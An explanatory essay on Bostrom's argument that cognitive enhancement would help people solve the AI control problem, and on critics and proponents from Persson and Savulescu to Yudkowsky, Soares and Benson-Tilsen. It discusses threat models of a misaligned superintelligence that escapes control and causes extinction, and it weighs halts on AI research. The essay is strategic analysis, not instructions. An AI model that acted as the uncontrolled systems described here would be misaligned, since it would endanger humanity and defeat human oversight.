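# Would Smarter People Make Advanced AI Safer? Bostrom's Argument on Cognitive Enhancement and Its Critics

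## Bostrom's question and his tentative answer

Cognitive enhancement is any means of raising human intellectual ability. Drugs, brain implants and embryo selection would all count. In embryo selection, parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose among their embryos based on genetic scores that predict a trait. Later writers also use the term "human intelligence amplification". Writers disagree about how enhancement would affect artificial intelligence, because greater ability might help people make powerful AI safe but might also help them build it sooner.

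Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, worked through this problem in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass human brains in general intelligence. He argued that such a machine could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. It might arrive through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and people would probably get only one chance to get it right. Bostrom's "control problem" is the problem of making a superintelligent AI do what its makers intend, which researchers now usually call alignment. Safety work is research that makes AI reliably do what people want, and capability work is research that makes AI more powerful.

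Bostrom writes on page 232 that smarter people would be more likely to solve the control problem, but that they could also hasten machine intelligence and so have less time to solve it. Earlier, on page 44, he invites readers to imagine AI research in a world where the average person is the intellectual peer of Alan Turing or John von Neumann. The research would probably advance quickly in such a world.

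Bostrom adds that most of his remarks apply equally to non-biological ways of improving individual or collective thinking, so much of the same reasoning covers better software or a better way of pooling knowledge. This fits the earlier definition in *Cognitive Enhancement*, by Bostrom and Sandberg, which covers improvements to both the mind's own information-processing systems and external ones.

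Bostrom expected the biological route to be slow. He estimated that picking the best of ten embryos would add at most about 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred about 18.8, assuming complete information about the common genetic variants involved. Allowing time for scientists to gather the data, parents to take up the practice and the children to grow up, he thought genetic methods were unlikely to affect society much before the middle of the century. Chapter 14 is mostly about whether more enhancement would be good or bad if somebody could supply it. In *Crucial considerations*, a July 2014 talk, Bostrom calls this finding the "sign" of a parameter, and he separates it from the question of how much leverage anyone has over the parameter.

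### Why the order of inventions matters

The argument starts from the principle of differential technological development, under which people should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and "accelerate the development of beneficial technologies", especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies (p. 230). On this view, a policy is good to the extent that it gives protective technologies a lead over dangerous ones.

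Scientists often object that steering technology is futile because somebody will build whatever is feasible. Bostrom observes that people almost never raise this objection when a policymaker proposes to increase research funding. Still, he grants much of the premise. His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In an endnote, he compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills.

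Even so, trying to influence technological development isn't necessarily futile. Research might stop, which a discussion of existential risk can hardly rule out. Even if every possible technology is eventually developed, it still matters when each one arrives, who develops it and under what circumstances. For example, Bostrom counts molecular nanotechnology among the dangerous technologies of the future. A superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology, but not the other way around. Humanity would therefore face only the dangers of superintelligence if it came first, but the dangers of both, one after the other, if nanotechnology came first.

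Taken alone, that is a reason to develop AI sooner, but it assumes that building superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks the risk would fall considerably over several decades, because people would have more time to work on the control problem, which researchers had only recently recognised. On an optimistic reading of history, people might also become more cooperative and better informed.

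Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the 2002 paper in which Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development". That paper already listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies with wide potential to reduce risk, with only the brief explanation that it can make people smarter individually and collectively. The same passage also recommended surveillance and getting superintelligence early. Nielsen doubts that the category is clear enough to guide long-run decisions. He has heard well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. Listing enhancement as risk-reducing therefore settles little, and Bostrom's 2014 argument is an attempt to make a better case.

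### Speeding up history

Higher intellectual ability would probably accelerate technology in general, including work on both AI capabilities and AI safety. To isolate the net effect, Bostrom first imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. Because every process would keep its pace relative to every other, this would amount to relabelling the units of time, and events would turn out the same. Acceleration therefore matters only when it speeds up some things more than others.

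He then imagines a lever, which he calls a macro-structural development accelerator. It speeds up technology and large-scale social change but leaves the pace of daily life as it is. If the lever is set to slow, more generations pass between one era and the next. Such slow change was the usual human condition. Fifty thousand years ago, a millennium might pass without a significant invention, though an average person's day may have been more eventful than it is now. Someone who found this lever would have to decide which way to move it.

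Bostrom's answer depends on the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. For example, the chance of an asteroid strike grows the longer humanity stays exposed, and the cumulative chance of a nuclear war grows the longer rival countries have no authority above them. A step risk belongs to a single transition, and its size depends mainly on preparation. Running across a minefield twice as fast, for example, does not halve the danger. The creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if the takeoff is fast, since it may matter little whether the takeoff lasts twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that the philosopher Toby Ord prefers the term "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.

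State risks are a reason to move the lever forward if humanity has a realistic prospect of reaching a much safer period, while step risks are usually a reason to hold it back and prepare. Bostrom judged the first reason weak at the time of writing. If technology stayed frozen at its current level, an existential catastrophe within a decade seemed to him very unlikely, so ten years of delay would add little risk, and ten more years of preparation might reduce the later step risks considerably. He also considered the argument that some coming step is certain to end in catastrophe, so delay would give more generations the chance to live before it. He rejected that certainty as too pessimistic.

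Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a minimalist model, credited to Binder (2021), in which the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that the background hazard is one in a thousand per year, and that another year of work would raise the chance of a safe transition from 80 to 81 per cent. The year's work would multiply the chance of success by 81/80, or 1.0125, while the background hazard would multiply it by 0.999, so waiting would be clearly better. If the work would raise the chance only to 80.05 per cent, it would be better not to wait.

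So the speed of large-scale change matters mainly through its effect on how well prepared humanity is at the critical step. In an endnote, Bostrom measures preparedness by how favourable conditions are and how well placed the key decision-makers are to act, not by how much effort went into preparing, so a large safety field that had found out nothing useful would not count as preparedness.

### Experience and foresight

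Cognitive enhancement would leave less time to prepare for advanced AI, but the people preparing would be more intelligent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the problem they are preparing for.

As an example of a problem that would make the trade a bad one, Bostrom imagines a future weapon that, once invented, gives every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The best preparation would be for countries to stop fighting one another before the weapon is invented, much as the members of the European Union did after centuries of war. This might happen through slow civilising processes, or through the shock of smaller disasters and the institutions built after them. If greater intelligence would not speed up this kind of learning much, enhancement would only bring the weapon sooner.

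He thinks the control problem is different because it calls for foresight, reasoning and theoretical insight, and it is less clear how more historical experience would help. Nobody can gain direct experience of an intelligence explosion until it is too late, and there are few useful historical precedents. The number of years before the event may therefore not matter much in itself. Bostrom focuses instead on two other quantities (p. 235): (a) how much intellectual progress people have made on the control problem by the time of the intelligence explosion, and (b) how much skill and intelligence is available then to carry out the best solutions and improvise whatever is missing.

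Enhancement plainly helps with (b). An endnote adds that international trust in the run-up may also be a factor, but this fits less well with the rest. Building trust between rival states seems similar to the problem of the future weapon, because it may depend more on time than on intelligence.

The effect on (a) is less obvious. Enhancement would bring the intelligence explosion forward, which is normally bad. But if the explosion comes sooner only because all intellectual progress is faster, people still do the same safety work beforehand, in fewer years. To a first approximation, then, enhancement is neutral. Bostrom gives two reasons to think it would be better than neutral.

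One of Bostrom's reasons is that progress on the control problem may depend more on extreme intellectual ability than progress on AI capabilities does. He expected experiments to play a large part in building AI but trial and error to play only a limited part in safety work. Greater intelligence can speed up experiments only so much. If the builders of AI have to wait for results while safety theorists mostly have to think, more brainpower should help the theorists more. Much of the argument depends on this premise, which is also the part most open to challenge, because critics deny that safety work would gain more than capability work and safety research has since become largely experimental.

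His other reason is that more capable individuals and societies are more likely to have the foresight to see why the control problem is important and make it a priority. Finding promising approaches to such an unfamiliar problem may also take unusual good sense. Enhancement could therefore increase the total amount of safety work by bringing more people to the subject, even if no safety researcher became any faster. His evidence is slight. In an endnote, he reports his impression that people with a serious interest in the control problem came disproportionately from one extreme end of the intelligence distribution, though he allows that there may be other explanations. He also predicted that if the field became fashionable, "mediocrities and cranks" would flood it, which would weaken the link between ability and concern for safety as the field grew.

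### A numerical illustration

Some invented figures illustrate the structure of the argument. Suppose powerful AI requires 100 units of capability work and researchers complete 5 a year, so it arrives in 20 years. Safety researchers complete 3 units a year, or 60 by then. Now suppose enhancement speeds up capability work by half, to 7.5 units a year, and let its effect on safety work vary.

| Case | Capability work per year | Safety work per year | Years until AI | Safety work done by then |
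|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 5 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Both rise by half | 7.5 | 4.5 | 13.3 | 60 |
| Safety work doubles | 7.5 | 6 | 13.3 | 80 |
| Safety work rises by a fifth | 7.5 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 48 |

The safety work done before AI arrives equals the original 60 units multiplied by the speed-up in safety work and divided by the speed-up in capability work, so only the ratio of the two speed-ups matters. If both kinds of work speed up by half, the total stays at 60 units, which is Bostrom's neutral case. His two reasons support expecting something like the 80 units. Anyone who thinks capability work gains more should expect something like the 48, even though safety researchers would be working faster than before.

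If capability work speeds up by half, 20 years shrink to 13.3. Preparation that needs calendar time, such as slowly building trust between governments, then loses a third of its time, even if safety work doubles. Whether the extra 20 units of safety work make up for this loss depends on how much of the danger is a technical problem, which the arithmetic doesn't show.

The later enhancement comes, the less good or harm it does. If the enhanced researchers start work only after ten years, half the capability work is complete, and the rest takes 6.7 years instead of ten. Safety work then reaches 70 units in the favourable case and 54 in the unfavourable one. Enhancement that comes after powerful AI has no effect on the result.

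### How far the conclusion reaches

Bostrom says on page 236 that "we might tentatively conclude that cognitive enhancement is desirable", at least for the existential risks of an intelligence explosion. He extends the point to other existential risks that call for foresight and reliable abstract reasoning. He does not extend it to challenges that people meet by adapting step by step to changes they have lived through, or by letting culture and institutions mature over generations.

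He also does not put enhancement among his top priorities. His two main recommendations in the final chapter are strategic analysis and building a capable community of supporters. Biological enhancement appears on page 259 among the opportunities that "may also occasionally arise". In *Crucial considerations*, his "best guess" is that faster progress in enhancement would be good. In the same list of very tentative judgements, he would like computer hardware to advance more slowly and AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would.

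The conclusion also depends on a moral standpoint. Bostrom reasons from what he calls the impersonal perspective, on which everybody counts equally whenever they live, and bringing happy people into existence has great value. On a person-affecting perspective, only the interests of people who already exist or will exist in any case count. Speed then looks much more attractive, since a superintelligence that went well might save people who would otherwise die of old age. An enhancement that hastened AI could then be welcome for that reason, although the impersonal argument treats the faster arrival as a drawback. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the 2026 paper, takes the person-affecting view. Bostrom explains in a note to the online version that he put off the impersonal analysis and might never do it, so the paper leaves his 2014 argument unchanged.

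Bostrom also warns of side effects from "technology couplings", a term he owes to Carl Shulman. Two technologies are coupled when developing one has a robust tendency to bring about the other, either because people need the second to get the first or because the second is the obvious next step. His main example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. Even someone who thinks emulations would be safer than other AI should hesitate to promote them, because the research might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some features of the brain without reproducing human motives. Bostrom expects neuromorphic AI to be less safe than AI of a purely artificial design.

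Enhancement is also coupled to other technologies. Bostrom notes that a push for it might, depending on the method, speed up genetic selection and engineering for traits other than intelligence. On page 39, he imagines governments that encourage selection for docility and obedience in everyone outside the ruling clan. In the 2014 talk, he says synthetic biology "looks bad" for existential risk, but he sees a difficult trade-off if it would also improve enhancement. The method of enhancement therefore matters. Embryo selection mostly needs large amounts of genetic data and no deep understanding of how genes shape the mind, so it would probably teach AI developers little. Brain implants are more doubtful because the neuroscience behind them might also help people build AI modelled on the brain.

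## The view that smarter people would make AI more dangerous

Bostrom's tentative yes holds only if safety work gains at least as much from extra intelligence as capability work does. Several writers have argued that dangerous work would gain more. Early versions of this argument were about malicious people who might acquire better weapons. Later versions also include well-meaning people who build AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

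### Better science for malicious people

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could lead to "ultimate harm". They reasoned that a population as large as humanity will contain a morally corrupt minority, and that greater cognitive ability would help that minority develop and use nuclear or biological weapons (summarised in Gordon and Ragonese, *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, 2022). Persson and Savulescu accept that smarter people would deal better with new diseases, asteroids and climate change, but still see the danger as a good reason not to pursue cognitive enhancement without pursuing moral enhancement at the same time. Moral enhancement here means treatments, chiefly drugs, that would strengthen altruism and empathy.

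Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would release an engineered plague if able to make one. If ten thousand people have the necessary skill, there is about a one in a thousand chance that one of them would do so. If enhancement and better tools spread the skill to ten million people, the expected number who would do so is one. The risk rises even if nobody becomes crueller and the average person becomes wiser, because one person is enough to release a plague.

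Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that cognitive enhancement may make moral enhancement possible by speeding up science. Persson and Savulescu admit that effective moral enhancement would need significant scientific advances. Gordon and Ragonese make the same point, describing a "spinning wheel of delays" in which holding back cognitive enhancement also delays the moral enhancement that is supposed to make it safe. They also cite the philosopher John Harris's objection that people would die in the meantime of diseases that enhanced researchers might have cured.

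These replies show that waiting has drawbacks, but they don't show that the waiting period would be safe if cognitive enhancement went ahead. Gordon and Ragonese take the danger seriously enough to propose that, at first, only researchers working on moral enhancement should receive cognitive enhancement. Once those researchers had found a safe and effective form of moral enhancement, other people could have cognitive enhancement too, provided they accepted moral enhancement first.

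J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon object that nobody can cleanly separate cognitive enhancement from moral enhancement. Moral reasoning is partly a cognitive skill, so a treatment that improved reasoning might also improve some moral capacities. This weakens the case for a strict order between the two, though a person who reasons well about ethics but doesn't care about it could still be dangerous.

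The argument needs some adjustment before it applies to AI. Persson and Savulescu were concerned with deliberate harm, whereas the control problem arises even if everyone who builds AI means well. In both cases, enhancement might increase people's power faster than their restraint. The proposal to enhance selected researchers could also be adapted to AI by enhancing only the people working on AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser considered that idea in 2013, after an argument about economic growth had given AI researchers a different reason to worry about speed.

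### Insights that have to come in order

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In June 2013 he questioned an assumption he had grown up with, that economic growth was good for humanity's chances. He argued that slower growth might be better if the future depends on whether safe or unsafe AI comes first, because growth would help unsafe AI more.

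Yudkowsky thought safe AI would require a theory of how a system can keep improving itself without losing its original goals. He expected the theory to consist of insights that build on one another, so extra teams could do little to shorten the work. Developers of unsafe AI could combine many separately developed pieces and use computing power to make up for gaps in their understanding, so he thought they would gain more from a richer world, which has more researchers and more computers. He would have preferred unsafe AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

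Suppose the theory needs ten insights and each takes two years once the previous one is in place. Safety researchers then finish in 20 years. Suppose also that unsafe AI needs 1,000 components and developers complete 40 a year, so they finish in 25 years, five years after the safety researchers. If growth doubles the number of people in both fields, developers finish in 12.5 years. Each insight still takes two years, so safety researchers have only six of the ten by then.

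Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought this a poor basis for judging growth. He broke the argument into five claims:

- The future depends mainly on whether AI is safe or unsafe.
- The decisive work will happen soon and has already begun.
- Safety depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
- The main difficulty in finding that theory, compared with building unsafe AI, is that the steps must come in order.
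- A small boost to the economy noticeably changes how much AI research happens in parallel.

Christiano gave none of these five claims a probability above one half, and put the chance that all are true below one per cent. Yudkowsky answered that a long list can make almost anything look improbable. He gave odds of 5:1 or 10:1 on the claim about what the future depends on, and dismissed the claim about timing as irrelevant. He gave the two claims about theory combined odds of between 2:1 and 4:1, and the claim about growth's effect on AI research odds of 10:1 or better. If the claims are independent and the last odds are taken as 10:1, the combined probability is roughly 50 to 66 per cent. The two men's estimates therefore differ at least fifty-fold, and both rest more on intuition than on evidence.

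Christiano also argued that growth is beneficial because it speeds up most things people are trying to do, including education and better decision-making, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. Fewer wars and accidents would therefore occur before any given technological milestone. Yudkowsky replied that the right comparison is with a world that reached the present level of development ten years sooner, and that it is much less obvious that such a world would be better prepared for AI. He conceded that the other benefits of growth might still outweigh the harm, and the debate left him less sure of his conclusion.

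Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that he had the effect of economic growth on parallel work backwards. If the economy grows while the population stays about the same size, each person gets more done in a lifetime, as if they had more time. One person can then do in sequence the work that several people would have shared, without a newcomer having to start from scratch.

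Grace's reply fits cognitive enhancement even better than it fits growth, because enhancement acts directly on what one mind can do. In the illustration, enhanced theorists might need only one year for each insight and finish in ten years, ahead of developers who had doubled their own speed. If each insight still took 18 months, the theorists would need 15 years and would be too late. Yudkowsky's argument about growth therefore doesn't settle whether enhancement would make AI more dangerous, and he later supported enhancement as part of a plan that also holds AI back.

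### Muehlhauser's five considerations

Muehlhauser, who was then MIRI's executive director, applied this kind of reasoning to enhancement itself in 2013, a year before *Superintelligence* appeared. He called his thoughts quickly sketched and provisional, and noted that colleagues including Yudkowsky disagreed with some of them. He weighed five considerations:

1. Safe AI might be so difficult that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build it, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unsafe AI given a few more decades, plenty of computing power and trial and error. Enhancement, or emulation of human brains, would then have to come first. Muehlhauser doubted this. He thought people in the 130 to 170 range could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and weren't in a race.
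2. Safety researchers could gain an advantage by keeping an enhancement technique secret. He thought this would be very hard, unless the technique had some drawback, such as a 10 per cent chance of cancer, that only the most dedicated would accept.
3. A powerful technique would probably spread widely and speed up the economy and science in general. This would be good or bad depending on whether faster-growing worlds handle AI better.
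4. Enhancement might improve rationality and philosophical ability, so that more people noticed the danger and responded sensibly.
5. Enhancement might make designers' intelligence and understanding more important in AI development, relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge. Muehlhauser thought this was right but probably too small an effect to change the outcome.

He thought the most important considerations were the general acceleration and the worry that people might lack the philosophical skill to build safe AI, however high their IQs were. The benefits on the list depend on unusual circumstances or uncertain facts about the mind, whereas almost any technique that many people used would cause acceleration. He leaned, "sadly", towards thinking that slower-growing worlds have a better chance, so he leaned against enhancement too. He described feeling gleeful about some economic news,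 then remembering that it was bad on his own view.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expect enhancement to speed up research of every kind, and both regard safety as a problem that requires insight. They lean toward opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether a general speed-up is harmful in itself. Bostrom treats it as roughly neutral, so even a modest advantage for safety makes enhancement desirable. Muehlhauser considers it harmful, so the advantage for safety must be large enough to make up for that harm.

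Muehlhauser also questioned Bostrom's hope that more capable people would have the foresight to take the control problem seriously. He was not confident that rationality and philosophical skill keep rising with IQ beyond about 140. He cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on the differences between IQ and rationality, and said he knew too many people with high IQs who would count it as a success if an AI simply maximised a mathematical measure of complexity. He claimed, as a hopeful sign, that atheism becomes more common as IQ rises above 140. But the study he linked showed only that the most prestigious scientists are more often atheists than other scientists are, which is weak support for a claim about IQ.

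One reply was that Muehlhauser had asked too narrow a question. Even if a team with IQs around 150 could eventually design a safe AI, it might be more likely than a smarter team to believe wrongly that it had already done so. If there is only one chance, avoiding this mistake matters as much as being able to find the answer, and greater intelligence might help a good deal in avoiding it.

### Objections collected by a supporter

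Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and now works on human intelligence amplification. He set out the case in favour in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) and the reasons against in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026). He says he doesn't believe many of the reasons against as stated, although some give him "real pause". In *New cause area* (March 2026), he was still unsure but thought enhancement was probably "quite helpful" for reducing existential risk.

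Benson-Tilsen considers large gains, perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points. He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, since restricting it to people with good intentions seems to him unworkable and ethically fraught. This assumption rules out Muehlhauser's secret technique and probably the selective first stage that Gordon and Ragonese propose. He also assumes that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would kill everyone unless somebody had solved alignment, and that alignment is extremely difficult. Readers who think people could survive an imperfectly aligned AI will find the objections less alarming. Each objection compares how much enhancement would speed up a dangerous process with how much it would speed up a protective one.

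One objection is that smarter people would speed up long-range AI research. Benson-Tilsen separates near-term work, which scales up proven ideas in large training runs, from the "blue-sky" research that brings AGI closer over decades. Near-term work needs money, chips and electricity, while blue-sky research lacks difficult new ideas and so would gain more from added brainpower. It may also attract very able people, who often like ambitious technical puzzles they can pursue alone. Governments can detect a large data centre but would struggle to detect, or even define, a new theory that someone develops on an ordinary computer.

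This objection limits Bostrom's point that capability work has to wait for experiments, which may be true of large training runs but not of the theoretical work behind the next generation of methods. Near-term research could also benefit indirectly from enhancement, because it has the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people. Benson-Tilsen notes that talented people have kept joining the field despite many public warnings about the risk.

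A second worry is that enhancement would help regulation and persuasion very little. The case for restricting AI already exists, and the remaining work is largely explaining it, which is slow. Policymakers need time to understand the danger, deal with their feelings about it and negotiate rules, all while handling other business. Most people alive today would not receive much enhancement, so they would not do any of this faster. Benson-Tilsen thinks the result could resemble tax evasion or media piracy, where rule-breakers can outpace enforcers. Past some threshold, regulators might lose control. Conflict between countries over enhancement could also make agreement on AI harder.

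Of the four objections to Bostrom's argument, this one seems the hardest to answer. His conclusion doesn't cover dangers that require slow social learning, and AI may be one of these dangers if its safety depends heavily on treaties and public opinion.

Benson-Tilsen also lists reasons why alignment research might make poor use of extra talent. Capability researchers can try many ideas on systems that partly work, and they can combine a new training method with many existing designs. Alignment researchers, on this view, cannot yet study the systems that matter most, and they often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions fails. Newcomers have to understand most of these failures before they can contribute anything, so adding people leads to duplicated effort. The work may also depend more on patience, humility and good judgement, which IQ predicts less well than technical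 problem-solving.

The last point is an example of a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law, that the part of a task that doesn't speed up limits the gain on the whole. If half of alignment work depends on traits that enhancement doesn't change, and enhanced researchers do the other half twice as fast, the whole takes three quarters of the original time, a speed-up of one third. If capability work speeds up by half, the 60 units of safety work in the earlier illustration fall to about 53.

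Benson-Tilsen adds that alignment needs more extremely able people, whereas capability research can also make good use of the moderately able. If so, even modest methods such as embryo selection would favour alignment, because a small shift in the average has its largest proportional effect at the extremes, provided scores keep their usual bell-shaped spread. On that assumption, if a whole generation gained the 11.5 points that Bostrom estimated for choosing the best of ten embryos, the share with IQs above 115 would grow to about two and a half times its current size, and the share above 145 to more than nine times.

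The fourth objection is that equal speed-ups would still leave safety behind. Anyone hoping to build an aligned AI powerful enough to prevent the creation of unsafe ones must make most of the same capability advances as everyone else and also solve alignment. If unsafe AI is already on course to arrive first, speeding up capability and alignment work equally would make it arrive sooner. This alone shows only that enhancement wouldn't help, since unsafe AI would come first either way. It becomes a reason to expect harm if the lost years could have been used for something that enhancement doesn't speed up, such as reaching an international agreement to stop developing advanced AI.

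Benson-Tilsen's list also includes a version of Persson and Savulescu's worry. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, he would do little damage, but without it the change would be disastrous. Enhancing IQ might do similar harm to a society that already builds dangerous technology unwisely, to the extent that wisdom and IQ are separate traits.

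### When faster growth lowers total risk

Acceleration can look better in economic models. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell model an economy in which technology raises consumption but can also create or reduce existential risk, and in which society can give up some consumption for safety. In their model, faster progress may raise the risk in the short run but typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

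Faster growth can reduce total risk partly because society spends less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous period carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent if the period lasts 100 years, but about 4.9 per cent if it lasts 50. Richer people also value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they are willing to sacrifice more for safety. With good policy, the yearly risk rises with technology and then falls, and growth brings the safer period closer.

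These results depend on governments responding well to the danger, which Benson-Tilsen questions in the objection about regulation. Also, spending less time at each level reduces only state risks. If creating superintelligence is a step risk, doing so sooner does not lower the risk and may raise it by leaving less time to prepare.

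## The view that people should be made smarter before AI is built

Bostrom and Muehlhauser asked what enhancement would do if AI research continued. Other writers want to delay AI, enhance human intelligence in the meantime, and leave the control problem to people better able to solve it.

### From a forum debate to a book

In 2009, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, debated whether greater intelligence would reduce existential risk. Supporters cited studies that linked higher average intelligence to better government. Critics replied that good government could equally be the cause, since it produces good schools, and that clever people may simply become better at defending false beliefs.

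Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI strategy, turned the idea into a plan in 2011. He thought people were at best just smart enough to build an unsafe superintelligence, and that building a safe one would probably require more ability. He therefore proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as capable as John von Neumann, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up. He also suspected that the risk of accidentally building unsafe AI first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, in which case a small enhancement could increase the risk.

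Yudkowsky took the other side at the time. He had written in 2008 that he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people built a safe AI before anyone else did, but that he would be hard to persuade to slow down and wait for them. By March 2023 he had given up on the race to build a safe AI first. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a letter in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He would have liked to exempt AI trained only on biology, and said in an interview soon afterwards that he hoped such systems could help make people smarter.

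### What Yudkowsky and Soares propose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, gives their case for enhancement. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that people are not yet smart enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they had really learned something about making gold or only thought they had. A mistake with superintelligence, unlike one in alchemy, might leave no chance to try again.

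They care less about speed than about producing people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann, who would notice their own rationalisations and rarely expect an idea to work when it doesn't. Such judgment would answer the worry, raised in reply to Muehlhauser, that an able team might wrongly believe it had succeeded. However, no experiment shows that higher intelligence brings this kind of calibration, and Muehlhauser doubted that rationality keeps pace with IQ at the top of the range.

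Yudkowsky and Soares would rather have enhanced people than AIs do alignment research, because people already share human motives. They do not treat this as a guarantee, and they accept that a power grab is a reasonable fear. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in well-designed institutions. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal on the same website to biotechnology researchers and funders, adds that smarter people might also write better treaties and regulations if alignment proved too hard even for them.

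Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work in practice, and they want other approaches tried as well. They are much more certain that the AI companies would have to shut down first. Enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to do the work. People who dislike enhancement can therefore support the shutdown and argue about enhancement later.

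### How a halt changes the question

Bostrom had to ask whether enhancement would help safety work more than capability work, because faster capability work leaves less time for safety. A halt on AI research removes this drawback if it holds. If research stops for 40 years and ordinary safety researchers complete 3 units of work a year, they complete 120 units in all. If enhanced researchers join after 25 years and raise the rate by only a fifth, the total rises to 129. In a 20-year race without a halt, ordinary researchers would complete 60 units. If enhancement raised their rate by a fifth but sped up capability work by half, the race would end sooner and they would complete only 48.

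But the halt also has to stop enhanced people from working on AI, including theoretical research that governments would struggle to detect. If that research continued, so would the race, only more slowly. The plan also has to start with a political agreement, and Benson-Tilsen's objections suggest that enhancement would do little to bring one about.

A long halt would also prolong state risks such as nuclear war, and it looks much worse on a person-affecting view.

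### Benson-Tilsen's reasons for expecting enhancement to help

Benson-Tilsen begins *HIA and X-risk part 1* with the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord devised in 2006 to expose bias towards the status quo. Anyone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad should ask whether lowering it would also be bad. If they think it would, they need a reason to believe the present level is the best one. Benson-Tilsen thinks making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk and today's level is unlikely to be ideal, so higher intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

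He admits that this is not really a proof. Someone who believes that slower-growing worlds handle AI better can reply that less intelligence would have reduced the risk. Wei Dai's conjecture raises another difficulty, since ten extra points might add danger even if fifty would remove it. The test is useful mainly against people who oppose enhancement without explaining why the current level of intelligence is special.

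His central argument is that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Surgery takes more knowledge than cutting someone open with a knife, and drawing useful power from a pile of nuclear material is harder than making it melt down. Likewise, he thinks building an AI that benefits humanity requires more understanding than building one that kills everyone, so making people smarter should help more with the beneficial kind.

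Enhancement could speed up AI research without making safe AI arrive before unsafe AI. Suppose unsafe AI requires ten new ideas, safe AI requires those ten and twenty more, and researchers find one a year. Unsafe AI is then possible after ten years and safe AI after thirty. If enhancement doubles the rate from the start, unsafe AI is possible after five years and safe AI after fifteen. Unsafe AI still arrives first, and sooner than before, unless the world halts its development. Enhancement would shorten the halt needed from twenty years to ten. The argument therefore supports enhancement as a way to shorten a halt, but gives it little support if developers are racing to build AI without one.

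Much the same is true of Benson-Tilsen's point about problems that allow only one attempt. People trying to build a powerful AI of any kind can learn from repeated failures, but people trying to build a safe one may not survive their first serious failure, so they have to rely on foresight, as Bostrom also argued. Benson-Tilsen extends the point to designing a good government, since a country has only one and can rarely start again. But foresight takes time, and developers who are free to keep trying may build a powerful AI before the theorists work out how to make one safe.

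Benson-Tilsen's other arguments are about motives. AI companies promise cures, cheap energy and general abundance. He argues that if millions of very able people were already supplying these things, people would have less reason to take the risk of building AI, and the public would have less sympathy for those who did. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and might think further ahead. He also suggests that some gifted children turn to AI because school and bullying have damaged their trust in other people, but he doesn't know whether this is true of 4 per cent or 40 per cent of them.

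*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a reason to expect the opposite. AI developers might hurry because they feared that enhanced people would overtake or stop them, and a government might hurry too if a rival were enhancing its population and keeping the method to itself. These fears could begin as soon as an enhancement programme looked credible, while the abundance would come only after the children had grown up.

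Smarter AI researchers might also recognise the danger of what they were building. Benson-Tilsen compares them to people who understand exponential growth well enough to be alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He accepts that clever people deceive themselves when it suits them, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete. If most of the clearly smartest people opposed AGI, other researchers would also find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance.

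Unlike the arguments about ideas and foresight, these arguments about motives don't assume a halt to AI development, because a change in people's motives could itself slow it down. They do require large numbers of enhanced people to reach adulthood before AGI arrives.

### What embryo selection can do

Embryo selection is the only genetic method parents can buy now. A clinic fertilises several eggs, grows the embryos for some days, and genetically tests a few cells from each. A computer then adds up the estimated effects of many thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a score.

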